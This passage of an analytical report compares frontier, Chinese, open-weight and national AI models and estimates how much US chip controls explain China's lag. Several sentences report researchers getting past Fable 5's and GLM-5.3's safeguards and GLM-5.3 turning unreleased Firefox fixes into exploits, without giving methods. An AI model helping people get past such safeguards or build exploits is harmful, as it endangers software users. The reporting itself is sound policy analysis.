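Before then the two lags differed, because Meta made the best open models and could buy all the chips it wanted. That helps explain why Epoch found an average lag of three months for open models up to October 2025 but seven months for Chinese models over nearly the same period. Today, a short open-weight lag and a short Chinese lag are the same finding.

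The best American open-weight model is Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1. Raschka puts it 177 days behind the frontier as of December 3, compared with 93 days for K3.1 Pro.

### What a downloader gets

A downloader mainly gets a trained model without paying to train it. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as K2, the main training run alone would have cost roughly $16 million at the prices and chip speeds DeepSeek reported for V3.

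The downloader can run the model on its own machines, so no data goes back to the developer. AISI adds that the developer can't later change or withdraw the downloaded copy. Even people who rent the model from a hosting company usually pay less than they would for a closed model. At list prices, one long attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the two cheaper models didn't get as far as Opus 4.6.

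Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it further on local languages, laws or medical records, or distill it into a smaller model using the token probabilities that owners of closed models hide.

### The memory for 2.8 trillion parameters

Running the best open model takes serious hardware. Kimi K3 uses only a small share of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token, but the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be in fast memory. The amount of memory depends on how many bits the operator uses for each parameter. An Nvidia H200 holds 141 gigabytes, and a standard server holds eight of them:

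| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | H200s needed | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.8 trillion × 2 bytes = 5.6 terabytes | 40 | 5 |
| 8 | 2.8 trillion × 1 byte = 2.8 terabytes | 20 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes | 10 | 2 |

Using fewer bits can make a model less accurate, though developers can limit the loss by training the model for it. With 4 bits, two servers have about 860 gigabytes of memory left for users' conversations. Their sixteen chips would cost $640,000 at $40,000 each, which a university or a ministry could afford. The order would also have fitted easily within the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for about 1,700 GPUs. A service for millions of people would need many such pairs of servers.

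Adapting the model can take far more memory than running it. By a common rule of thumb, retraining every parameter requires about 16 bytes for each, because the computer also has to store the values used to adjust it. For K3 that comes to 45 terabytes, or the memory of about 320 H200s. Most people avoid needing this much by freezing the original weights and training a small number of extra ones, which limits how much the model can change.

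Smaller open models need much less hardware. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one GPU scores 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

Besides hardware, running a downloaded model takes maintenance, security work and skilled engineers. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27 percent named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, 26 percent named security, privacy or compliance, and 24 percent named maintenance. Only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough. In South Asia, 31 percent cited a lack of specialist support, compared with 16 percent in North America.

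### Licenses, missing data and the next release

Open-weight models can also come with restrictions on commercial use. According to TechInformed, K3's license lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and exempts internal use from its main conditions. But some businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain user or revenue thresholds must carry its branding. Those terms would probably affect a national cloud company, though a hospital running the model for its own use could ignore them.

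None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of the training data. Without it, downloaders can't rebuild the model, check whether benchmark questions were in the data, or find out why the model is weak in a particular language. They can build on the finished model, but they learn only part of how to make the next one.

Users who download an open-weight model still depend on developers to release the next one. Meta led the open-weight field in 2024, but Epoch's data lists its Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba has also kept Qwen3-Max closed. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it first gave the model only to trusted partners. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes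 a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI who believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights.

Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights over the summer, and that Washington debated a ban but decided against it. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights tomorrow, existing copies would keep working but fall another month behind the frontier every month. Amazon would then be the best current supplier, though its model is already almost three months further behind than theirs.

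### Whether late access refutes the freezing claim

Compute controls haven't frozen the level of AI available to people in a country that can't train a frontier model, because that level rises with every major open-weight release. Open-weight models trail the frontier by three to ten months, a short lag that hasn't clearly grown, so it's hard to argue that these users are falling further behind. For translation, tutoring and most office work, a model several months old is nearly as useful as the newest one.

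The delay matters more where an adversary is using the newest model against you. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* notes that only a few hundred approved organizations have access to the American models that are best at hacking, and argues that open models may be the only realistic option most states have for cyber defense in the near term. Attackers can download the same models. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A country that is slow to install updates may therefore lose more from such a model than it gains.

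Open weights are much weaker evidence against the claim that no newcomer joins the leading group. A country that runs K3 has no more chips for experiments than it had before, and no control over what Moonshot publishes next. Its developers can build on a far better model than they could have trained themselves, but everyone else who downloaded it has the same starting point.

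## What firms in India, the Gulf and other countries have built

A country can take part in AI by using a frontier model that a foreign company runs, by adapting an open-weight model, or by training a new one. These need very different amounts of computing power, though news reports often call all three "building AI". Using a model takes a subscription. Adapting one can take from a few chips to several hundred. Training a new one on the scale of DeepSeek's V3 takes about 2,000 chips for two months, not counting experiments.

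People now use AI models almost everywhere, and developers in many countries adapt existing ones. Developers in several countries outside the United States and China also train new models, but most of these are much smaller or weaker than frontier models.

### Losing access to a frontier model

A country that uses frontier models but doesn't build its own depends on the companies that run them and on those companies' governments, and it can lose access quickly. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for cyber defense. On June 12, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way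 to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but CAISI also tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extremely strong.

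The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Users had been without it for just under nineteen days. Mythos 5 came back in stages. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reports that over 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access first, after the government approved them on June 26. On June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. Foreigners therefore fared worse than Americans only with Mythos 5, which few of them had been allowed to use before.

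Most foreign customers lost little, because Anthropic's other models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, which was only twelve days older than Fable 5. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, wrongly stated that Anthropic had to halt its activities for two weeks. His account of companies such as Shopify and Coinbase using Chinese open-weight models to cut costs is more reliable. The suspension gave foreign companies a second reason to use those models, since nobody else can switch off a copy they have downloaded.

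A longer suspension would have been much more disruptive. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, is giving 50,000 employees in 56 countries access to Claude and building products on it for banks and hospitals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that this kind of control can cover any internal tool or automated agent that passes data to a restricted model, and foreign staff who use the model indirectly.

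### Why a limit on models differs from a limit on chips

A government can cut off access to a model in an afternoon and restore it just as fast. A ban on chip sales works slowly, because the buyer keeps the chips it already has. It is also harder to undo, because a laboratory that gets its chips two years late has missed two years of experiments. Fable 5's users lost nineteen days of one product.

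The two limits also affect different people. Chip controls hold back developers and data center owners, but most of the world can still use the finished American models. Limits on access to those models hold back users. They don't reduce a foreign developer's supply of chips, so they hurt that developer mainly if it was distilling the restricted model.

Models are easier to replace than chips. Someone who loses Fable 5 can switch to an OpenAI model or a downloaded Chinese one the same day and will hardly notice the difference for most work. A laboratory that can't get Nvidia's chips has to use Huawei's, if it can get those, and rewrite much of its software.

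The June order was also broader in one respect than any chip rule, because it treated French and South Korean citizens the same as Chinese citizens. The United States has always let its closest partners buy chips freely. In June 2026, users in Paris or Seoul therefore had less secure access to models than to chips, although the interruption was short and has not yet been repeated on that scale.

### K2 Think: adapting a Chinese model in Abu Dhabi

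In September 2025, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati technology company G42 launched K2 Think, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. MBZUAI and G42 (2025) announced that the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed flagship reasoning models twenty times larger. K2 Think is a good example of how AI spreads because its makers described each step.

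*K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that had no special training in reasoning. The developers first trained it on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public collection of long worked solutions generated by another Chinese model that was also built on Qwen2.5-32B. Most of the gain in mathematics came in the first third of this training. They then used reinforcement learning on about 92,000 problems whose answers a program could check.

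The last stage changed how the system answers without changing the model's weights. An outside language model reads the question and drafts a plan. K2 Think then writes three answers, and an outside model compares them in pairs and keeps the best. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the system scored 79.3 percent after the first stage, 86.3 after the second and 90.8 after the third. On the 2025 competition, it scored 72.1, 77.7 and 81.2 percent.

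The public version of K2 Think runs on chips from the American company Cerebras, which keep the whole model in on-chip memory and produce about 2,000 tokens a second, so a 32,000-token answer takes about 16 seconds. K2 Think is a Chinese base model, trained on Chinese-made answers and running on American hardware. The Emirati team contributed the reinforcement learning, the answering procedure and careful testing, and also reported the experiments that failed.

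The boldest claim was that K2 Think was the best open model at difficult mathematics. Cheng and colleagues averaged four tests, weighting each by its number of questions. One of them, a set of Olympiad problems called Omni-MATH-HARD, has 173 of the 263 questions and so makes up 66 percent of the average. It was also the test on which K2 Think did best against other open models. The claim doesn't survive if the four tests count equally:

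| Model | Average weighted by questions | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, full system | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| K2 Think without planning or choosing among answers | 63.6 | 71.8 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 32B | 65.8 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4 | 77.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 67.2 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5 | 80.2 | 88.1 |

The second row matters more, because K2 Think had help from outside models and three tries at each question, while its rivals' figures are averages of single attempts. Without the help, the trained model scores lower on both averages than Nemotron 32B, which Nvidia had also made from Qwen2.5-32B. The Emirati team's training therefore produced a model about as good as those others were already making from the same base.

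Researchers at ETH Zurich published a rebuttal within days of the launch. They made the same complaints about the weighting and the outside help, and added that K2 Think's makers had tested some rivals at less than full strength. They also found that about half the Omni-MATH-HARD problems were in K2 Think's training data. This is the most damaging criticism, because the overall claim depends on that test.

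The paper also misstates a result on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Its text describes a large lead for K2 Think over OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20B, 64 percent to 42, but its table lists gpt-oss-20B at 73 percent, and the 42 belongs to a different model.

K2 Think scored 71 percent on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the same as DeepSeek's much larger R1 in the same tests. But it scored 10 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5, released a month before K2 Think, scored 29. A university can get close to the frontier in competition mathematics by adapting a free model, but broad knowledge is much harder to add afterwards, as DeepSeek had already found when it distilled R1 into smaller models.

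This kind of adaptation is common. Sarvam AI, the best-known Indian developer, built its earlier Sarvam M on the French model Mistral Small. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a new model for Tamil, finds that most open Tamil models are adaptations too. One, Tamil-LLaMA, is Meta's Llama 2 with 16,000 Tamil tokens added to its vocabulary and further training.

### India's new models

India has been able to buy Nvidia's best chips since 2022. The 2023 rule did not extend the license requirement to India, and the US government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's cap. Indian developers mainly lacked the money to buy or rent chips in large numbers.

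India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years. Private companies supply the chips and the state pays part of the rent. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) counts 14 such companies, with chips from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) puts the pool at more than 38,000 chips, which Indian startups and researchers can rent for about 65 rupees (roughly 70 cents) an hour. That is about a third of the price DeepSeek assumed for its H800s.

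The pool is large for a public program but small by frontier standards. Even if every chip in it were an H100, it would have less than half the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site and under 1 percent of Chinese companies' total. Most users also get only a little of it. According to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects by August. On average, each project could run about 55 chips for a month, enough to adapt a model or train a very small one.

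Sarvam, the exception, secured subsidies for 4,096 H100s, more than any other company, according to *Sarvam AI Launches 30B & 105B Models, Claims Edge Over Global Rivals*. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a government briefing, values the financial and computing support at 2.47 billion rupees, or about $27 million.

With those chips Sarvam trained two mixture-of-experts models from scratch, which it announced in February 2026. In Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company gives 12 trillion tokens for the larger model and 16 trillion for the smaller. Sarvam 105B uses about 10 billion parameters per token, so its pretraining took roughly

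6 × 10 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations,

or less than a quarter of what V3 took. If 4,096 H100s worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s did, they could finish that in six days. They could finish a run the size of V3's in about four weeks. Sarvam may not have had all its chips at once, and reinforcement learning and failed attempts would have used many of them. Still, on paper it had twice as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, and better ones, and it chose or was able to train only a much smaller model.

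In Sarvam's own tests, the 105B model performed about as well as gpt-oss-120B, the open-weight model that OpenAI had released the previous August. For example, it scored 88.3 percent on the 2025 AIME competition, compared with 90.0 for OpenAI's model. The gap was much wider in independent tests. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120B scored 33 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Sarvam 105B scored 18. Z.ai's small GLM-4.5-Air, from July 2025, scored 23. On difficult command-line tasks, GLM-4.5-Air succeeded 20.5 percent of the time and Sarvam 105B only 1.5 percent.

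Sarvam 105B was therefore well behind small open models that were already more than six months old and had never been at the frontier, so its lag behind the frontier must be considerably longer than six months. But Sarvam has improved quickly, since its earlier model, Sarvam M, scored 8 on the same index. Sarvam 105B also did relatively well on the agent part of the index, where it beat GLM-4.5-Air.

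Sarvam's strongest case is in Indian languages. It claims that its 105B model's answers were preferred about 90 percent of the time across 22 languages. Sarvam designed the test itself, starting from only 110 English prompts, and relied on foreign models to run it. Google's Gemini 3 was the judge, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote the reference answers. Independent results are scarce. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns that even IndicParam, which looks like an outside test, has authors from BharatGen, one of the developers it evaluates.

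Sarvam has a more tangible advantage in its vocabulary, which covers all 22 official Indian languages and so splits their words into fewer tokens. This makes each answer in Odia or Santali cheaper and faster to produce.

BharatGen, a publicly funded group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has worked on a smaller scale. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes its first model, which had 2.9 billion parameters and covered Hindi and English. Its successor, Param2, has 17 billion parameters and covers English and India's 22 official languages. Agaram 2.5B is smaller than either, but its developers trained it from scratch with Tamil as the priority, and as of October 2026 they knew of no larger model of that kind. None of these models is an attempt to reach the frontier, though they may be very useful to people whose languages the big companies neglect.

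Sahdev argues that India should subsidize data collection in its own languages rather than computing, because computing gets cheaper every year without the government's help and nobody else will collect good data in those languages. His argument is persuasive if the aim is good models for Indian users, who can wait a year for a given capability to become cheap. But it is a poor plan for reaching the frontier, because the leading labs benefit from the same falling prices.

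Computing power has also been hard to get lately. Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported in late October that Indian AI companies had funding but struggled to secure chips, memory and power. Two weeks earlier, the same newspaper had expected the IndiaAI suppliers to offer capacity to foreign customers as well. Indian developers are competing with buyers worldwide for scarce chips, so they can struggle to get them even when no law restricts sales.

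AM Intelligence, a company backed by the founders of the energy firm Greenko, has ordered 9,000 of Nvidia's newest Rubin chips for a site in Hyderabad, according to Business Standard's *AMI orders 9,000 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs, plans $8 bn capex* (2026). The company plans to rent out the capacity, so the chips may or may not be used to train Indian models.

### The Gulf: early promise and a great many chips

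By 2023, the United Arab Emirates was close to the front in open-weight models. That September, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, which it had trained from scratch on 3.5 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s. The model used all 180 billion parameters for every token, so training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used a year later. Falcon 180B ranked first among open models on Hugging Face when it was released, although it was weaker than GPT-4.

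The institute did not follow Falcon 180B with a larger model. Its next Falcon models had at most 34 billion parameters and competed with other small models. A change of strategy is at least as likely an explanation as the chip controls, even though the license requirement for the Emirates came a month after Falcon 180B. The institute had trained Falcon on rented Amazon machines, and licenses for the Gulf were obtainable, though slow.

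MBZUAI has since moved from adapting models to training its own from scratch, and in December 2025 it released the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2. The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) places the model above Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released fifteen months earlier, and just below Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released almost eight months earlier. By its makers' own ranking, then, K2-V2 was more than half a year behind a Chinese open-weight model.

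A month later the university used this base for a new version of K2 Think. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls the result "fully sovereign". That fairly describes the base model, but the later training included science questions from an Nvidia collection. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index by four points. It also cut, from 89 to 52 percent, the rate at which the model answered wrongly when it could have declined to answer. The university published the weights, code and training data, which very few developers do, so others can learn to make such a model as well as run one. The model could not yet use tools as an agent, the area where the leading companies were improving fastest.

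The Gulf's chip supply has grown much faster than its models have improved. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each. A GB300 is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so each allowance comes to nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Horinger had in August 2026. Microsoft received separate licenses for its data centers in the Emirates.

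Much of this capacity is for American companies. G42 is building the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE site for OpenAI, and Humain agreed to build a 500-megawatt data center with Elon Musk's xAI. The host countries gain income, expertise and perhaps some influence over the tenants, but the chips OpenAI rents in Abu Dhabi don't help develop Falcon or K2. Humain's own language model, ALLaM, is built mainly for Arabic. Some early versions started from Meta's Llama 2, while others were trained from scratch.

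### France and South Korea

French companies faced no American limits on buying chips. Former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, and the company trains its models from scratch. Its first Large model, released in February 2024, ranked second to GPT-4 in Mistral's own tests among models available to developers through an API. No other company outside the United States and China has come as close to matching the best models since 2022.

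Mistral trained Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200s, at a time when the largest American sites had the equivalent of hundreds of thousands. In late October 2026 it released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. Large 4 is a strong model, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight field in December 2026.

South Korea's government has gone furthest in distinguishing a new model from an adapted one. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national models from scratch, with state support for chips and data, and set a target of 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it eliminated two of them, NC AI and the internet company Naver's cloud division. Naver's scores were good enough, but the image-processing part of its model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry decided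 this broke the rules. The original K2 Think would not have counted as an Emirati model under the same test.

LG's K-EXAONE, with 236 billion parameters, was the strongest of the remaining entries and scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index that month. South Korea isn't short of chips either. In October 2025 Nvidia promised more than 260,000 to the government and companies including Samsung and Naver, though it will deliver them over several years.

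### Who has joined the leading group

Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index from time to time, so these scores, from January to April 2026, should not be compared with the ones from the autumn:

| Model | Country | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | August 2025 | 33 |
| K-EXAONE | South Korea | January 2026 | 32 |
| Mistral Small 4 | France | March 2026 | 27 |
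| GLM-4.5-Air | China | July 2025 | 23 |
| Sarvam 105B | India | February 2026 | 18 |
| Sarvam 30B | India | February 2026 | 12 |

The American and Chinese models in the table are small open ones, far from either country's best. The comparison is a little unfair to France, because Small 4 isn't Mistral's largest model. South Korea's best entry matched a free OpenAI model that was five months old, and India's was well below it.

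No country outside the United States and China has joined the leading group since 2022. France came closest, for a few months in early 2024, and the United Arab Emirates briefly led in open-weight models in 2023. Only China has a case for having joined, and that case is weak because it rests on Moonshot's few weeks near the top of one index in the autumn of 2026.

However, more countries can now train a respectable model from scratch. In 2022 India had nothing like Sarvam 105B, and Mistral did not exist. Four years later, a team with a few thousand chips and published training methods can make a model that is useful in the team's own language and passable at mathematics. That model is usually worse than the free ones the team could have downloaded, so most developers with smaller budgets adapt a free model instead.

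## How much of the lag the controls explain

China's best models have mostly trailed the American frontier by three to eight months since the start of 2025. We can't directly measure how much of that lag the chip controls caused, because we can't observe how far behind China would be without them.

Comparing the years before and after October 2022 doesn't show how much of the lag the controls explain, because nearly every model worth comparing came out under the controls. Smuggling, chip rental and stocks of older chips also weakened each new rule, so the controls took effect gradually and there is no single date after which the lag should have jumped.

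### What other causes would predict

China could trail for several reasons besides chips, and each would leave somewhat different traces:

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Money | Rich Chinese companies do better than poor ones, and extra funding shortens the lag |
| Talent | New methods appear first wherever the best researchers work |
| Data | Losing access to American models' answers hurts quickly |
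| A later start | The lag shrinks steadily as newcomers learn |
| Different aims | China puts its effort into using AI rather than into building the strongest models |
| Chips | Developers with money can't buy the chips they want, and the lag grows after the rules tighten |

Chinese companies' later start probably explains much of their lag in 2023, which then shrank quickly. It explains little of the lag now. DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in 2023, have overtaken older Chinese companies, and the lag stopped clearly shrinking in early 2025, before Chinese companies had caught up.

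Talent is harder to judge. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for local prices. OpenAI and Google also developed most of the big ideas, including reasoning models. But testing ideas takes chips, so the labs with the most chips would probably develop better methods even if researchers everywhere were equally good.

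Data matters too, judging by how hard Chinese companies work to collect Claude's answers. As for aims, Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services, and are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can). That could explain why the state hasn't put more money behind a few frontier laboratories, but it doesn't cover the laboratories' own aims. Epoch AI also sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that Beijing's priorities are shifting.

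### Money and chips are hard to separate

By Stanford HAI's count, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into AI in China. The figures leave out state funds, which matter more in China, and what large companies spend from their own profits. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

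McGuire disagrees that money explains most of the lag and chips only the remainder. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centers as their Chinese rivals in late 2025, and he thinks the main reason is that the Chinese companies couldn't get enough chips to fill more buildings. A shortage of chips also limits revenue, because a company with few chips can't serve many paying customers. If McGuire is right, subtracting the effect of money would also subtract part of the effect of the controls.

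For the largest Chinese companies, he is probably right. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's capital spending rose by 527 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $12.2 billion. That is more than Tencent's profit for the quarter. A company that can increase its spending sixfold in a year wasn't short of money before. The rise also counts against a projection, cited by McGuire, that such spending would stay largely flat. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, similarly told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been.

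DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, though, and most startups have less money. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Those two companies could not have come close to matching that spending even if Nvidia had been free to sell them any of its chips.

### Converting a compute deficit into months

Another approach is to ask how long a lag the chip shortage ought to cause. Suppose the leader's training compute grows by a factor g each year and the follower has one Dth as much. The leader was at the follower's current level L years ago, where g^L = D. Taking logarithms gives

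L = ln D / ln g.

Rhodium puts the American lead in total computing power at about six times. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, has the training compute of frontier models growing fivefold a year since 2020. So

L = ln 6 / ln 5 = 1.79 / 1.61 = 1.11 years, or about 13 months.

Each doubling of the deficit adds ln 2 / ln 5 years, which is about five months.

The calculation assumes that the national ratio also holds for the largest training runs and that a model's capability depends only on its training compute. Neither assumption is quite true. The growth rate is also uncertain, but Epoch AI's 90 percent interval of four to six times a year moves the result only between 12 and 15.5 months.

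A slowdown in the growth of training compute would matter more, because the same deficit would then mean a longer lag. Part of the growth has come from training runs getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects that to stop around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Without that increase, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, and a sixfold deficit would mean a lag of 17 months. Leading laboratories have also been able to grow faster than the world's chip supply because, according to Epoch AI, they still use only part of it. Once they use most of it, their growth will depend on chip production, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year. At that rate, a sixfold deficit would mean a lag of almost two years.

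### Why the measured lag is shorter

Thirteen months is much longer than any lag measured recently. The estimate's biggest omission is efficiency, which lets a follower match a more recent American model than the chip counts suggest. If efficiency improves threefold a year and compute grows fivefold, the leader's effective compute grows fifteenfold. With Epoch's best guess of tenfold efficiency gains, it grows fiftyfold.

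| Yearly growth in the leader's effective compute | Lag from a sixfold deficit | Lag from a twelvefold deficit | Added by each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (chip production only) | 23.5 months | 32.5 months | 9.1 months |
| 5 times (training compute only) | 13.4 months | 18.5 months | 5.2 months |
| 15 times (with threefold efficiency gains) | 7.9 months | 11.0 months | 3.1 months |
| 50 times (with tenfold efficiency gains) | 5.5 months | 7.6 months | 2.1 months |

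In the earlier example, where the follower had a sixth of the leader's chips, the lags were longer (20 and nine months) because neither side added chips.

The bottom two rows come close to the measured lags, but this is only weak support for the formula, which is flexible and could fit many histories. If distillation also makes Chinese compute three times as effective, the predicted lag from a sixfold deficit falls to two or three months, which is shorter than most measured lags. Either distillation helps less than that, or something other than chips is adding to the lag.

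Individual models can also lag by much less than the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. A tenfold deficit should have meant a lag of seven to ten months. R1 lagged by between one and four months, because several laboratories worked out how to build reasoning models within months of seeing that OpenAI had done it.

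Copying of this kind has limits. Even a laboratory that knew exactly how a rival's new model worked would need perhaps three months to train its own. American companies also read Chinese papers, which reduces how much copying helps Chinese laboratories catch up.

China can also concentrate its chips. RAND estimated in May 2025 that the United States had 77 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 12 percent, again a ratio of about six. RAND said China could still give a few high-priority projects all the compute they needed.

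### A slowdown that began before the controls

Training compute provides one of the few tests with data from before the first rule in October 2022. In January 2025 Epoch AI found that the training compute of large Chinese language models had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8 for those from elsewhere. In the best fit to the Chinese data, the growth rate changes in October 2021, a year before the rule.

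The controls can't have caused a slowdown that started before them. A likely explanation is that Chinese developers had been catching up quickly from a low base and then ran out of easy gains. The date of the slowdown isn't certain, but another way of fitting the data put it even earlier, in April 2021.

This doesn't rule out an effect from the controls. The regression allowed at most one break, so it could not have detected a second slowdown in 2023 or 2024. Growth might have recovered without the controls. The data also end before the H20 restrictions and most of the American building boom.

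At those growth rates, China's deficit in training compute grew by about two-thirds a year. By the formula, that should have lengthened the lag by two to four months a year, but the lag shrank over the same period. Up to early 2025, then, better methods and the diminishing effect of China's late start more than made up for the growing shortage of compute.

### Countries that could buy chips

No chip ban was in force against France, India or South Korea, yet their best models trail China's. Unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips is therefore not enough to reach the frontier, or even to catch up with China, which lacks that access.

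Some American companies have also fallen behind despite having plenty of chips. Amazon can buy or make as many as it likes, yet its open-weight model Ergo trails Moonshot's best. The comparison is a bit unfair because Amazon designed Ergo to be cheap, but Meta also lost its lead in open-weight models without ever running short of chips.

Mistral could buy any chip on the market and was probably limited by money, but a shortage of chips could still hold China back. China has far bigger technology companies, a larger home market and more AI researchers, so extra chips would probably do more there than in France.

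A better test of what limits a developer is what it could do with another billion dollars. Mistral or Sarvam would spend much of it on Nvidia chips, perhaps after a wait. A Chinese company could buy Huawei's weaker chips, rent chips abroad until November's rule, or break the law. Enough Chinese companies chose smuggled chips, despite the risk of prosecution, to support a trade worth billions of dollars, which suggests they were short of chips. Beijing's refusal of the H200 is the main evidence against a shortage, but the government made that decision, not the laboratories.

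### A rough estimate

Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. Suppose China had kept about 22 percent of the world's AI computing power, instead of the 12 percent in RAND's estimate, and the extra ten points had come out of the American share. The American lead in computing power would then be three to one instead of six to one, so the controls would have doubled it. Based on the bottom two rows of the table, that doubling adds two to three months to the lag.

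This estimate could easily be too high. Nvidia's Chinese revenue included chips for video games, and Chinese companies might not have kept up with the huge growth in American spending since 2023. If they would have bought only a sixth as many chips as American companies even without the controls, the controls had no effect on the ratio. The estimate could also be too low, because it ignores the experiments that Chinese laboratories never ran and the months their engineers spent getting Huawei's chips to work. And if followers benefit from new methods late, the row without efficiency gains is closer to the truth, and doubling the deficit adds five months to the lag.

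A reasonable guess is that the controls, as Washington enforced them until November 2026, account for two or three months of the lag. That would be a large part of a lag of three to eight months, but less than half for most of the models measured.

### What Chinese developers report

Chinese developers tend to blame chips for the lag. In January 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, told a conference in Beijing, "The truth may be that the gap is actually widening." GovConWire's *US Rules Create Chip Bottleneck for China’s AI Push*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the controls had discouraged many Chinese companies from attempting the most advanced AI. A lag measured on the best Chinese models can't capture that effect, because the companies that gave up have no models to measure.

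Tang's warning soon looked premature. Five months later, his company released GLM-5.2, which had a lag of about six months, shorter than V4 Pro's. Chip shortages are real, but a founder whose models are behind also has an incentive to blame them.

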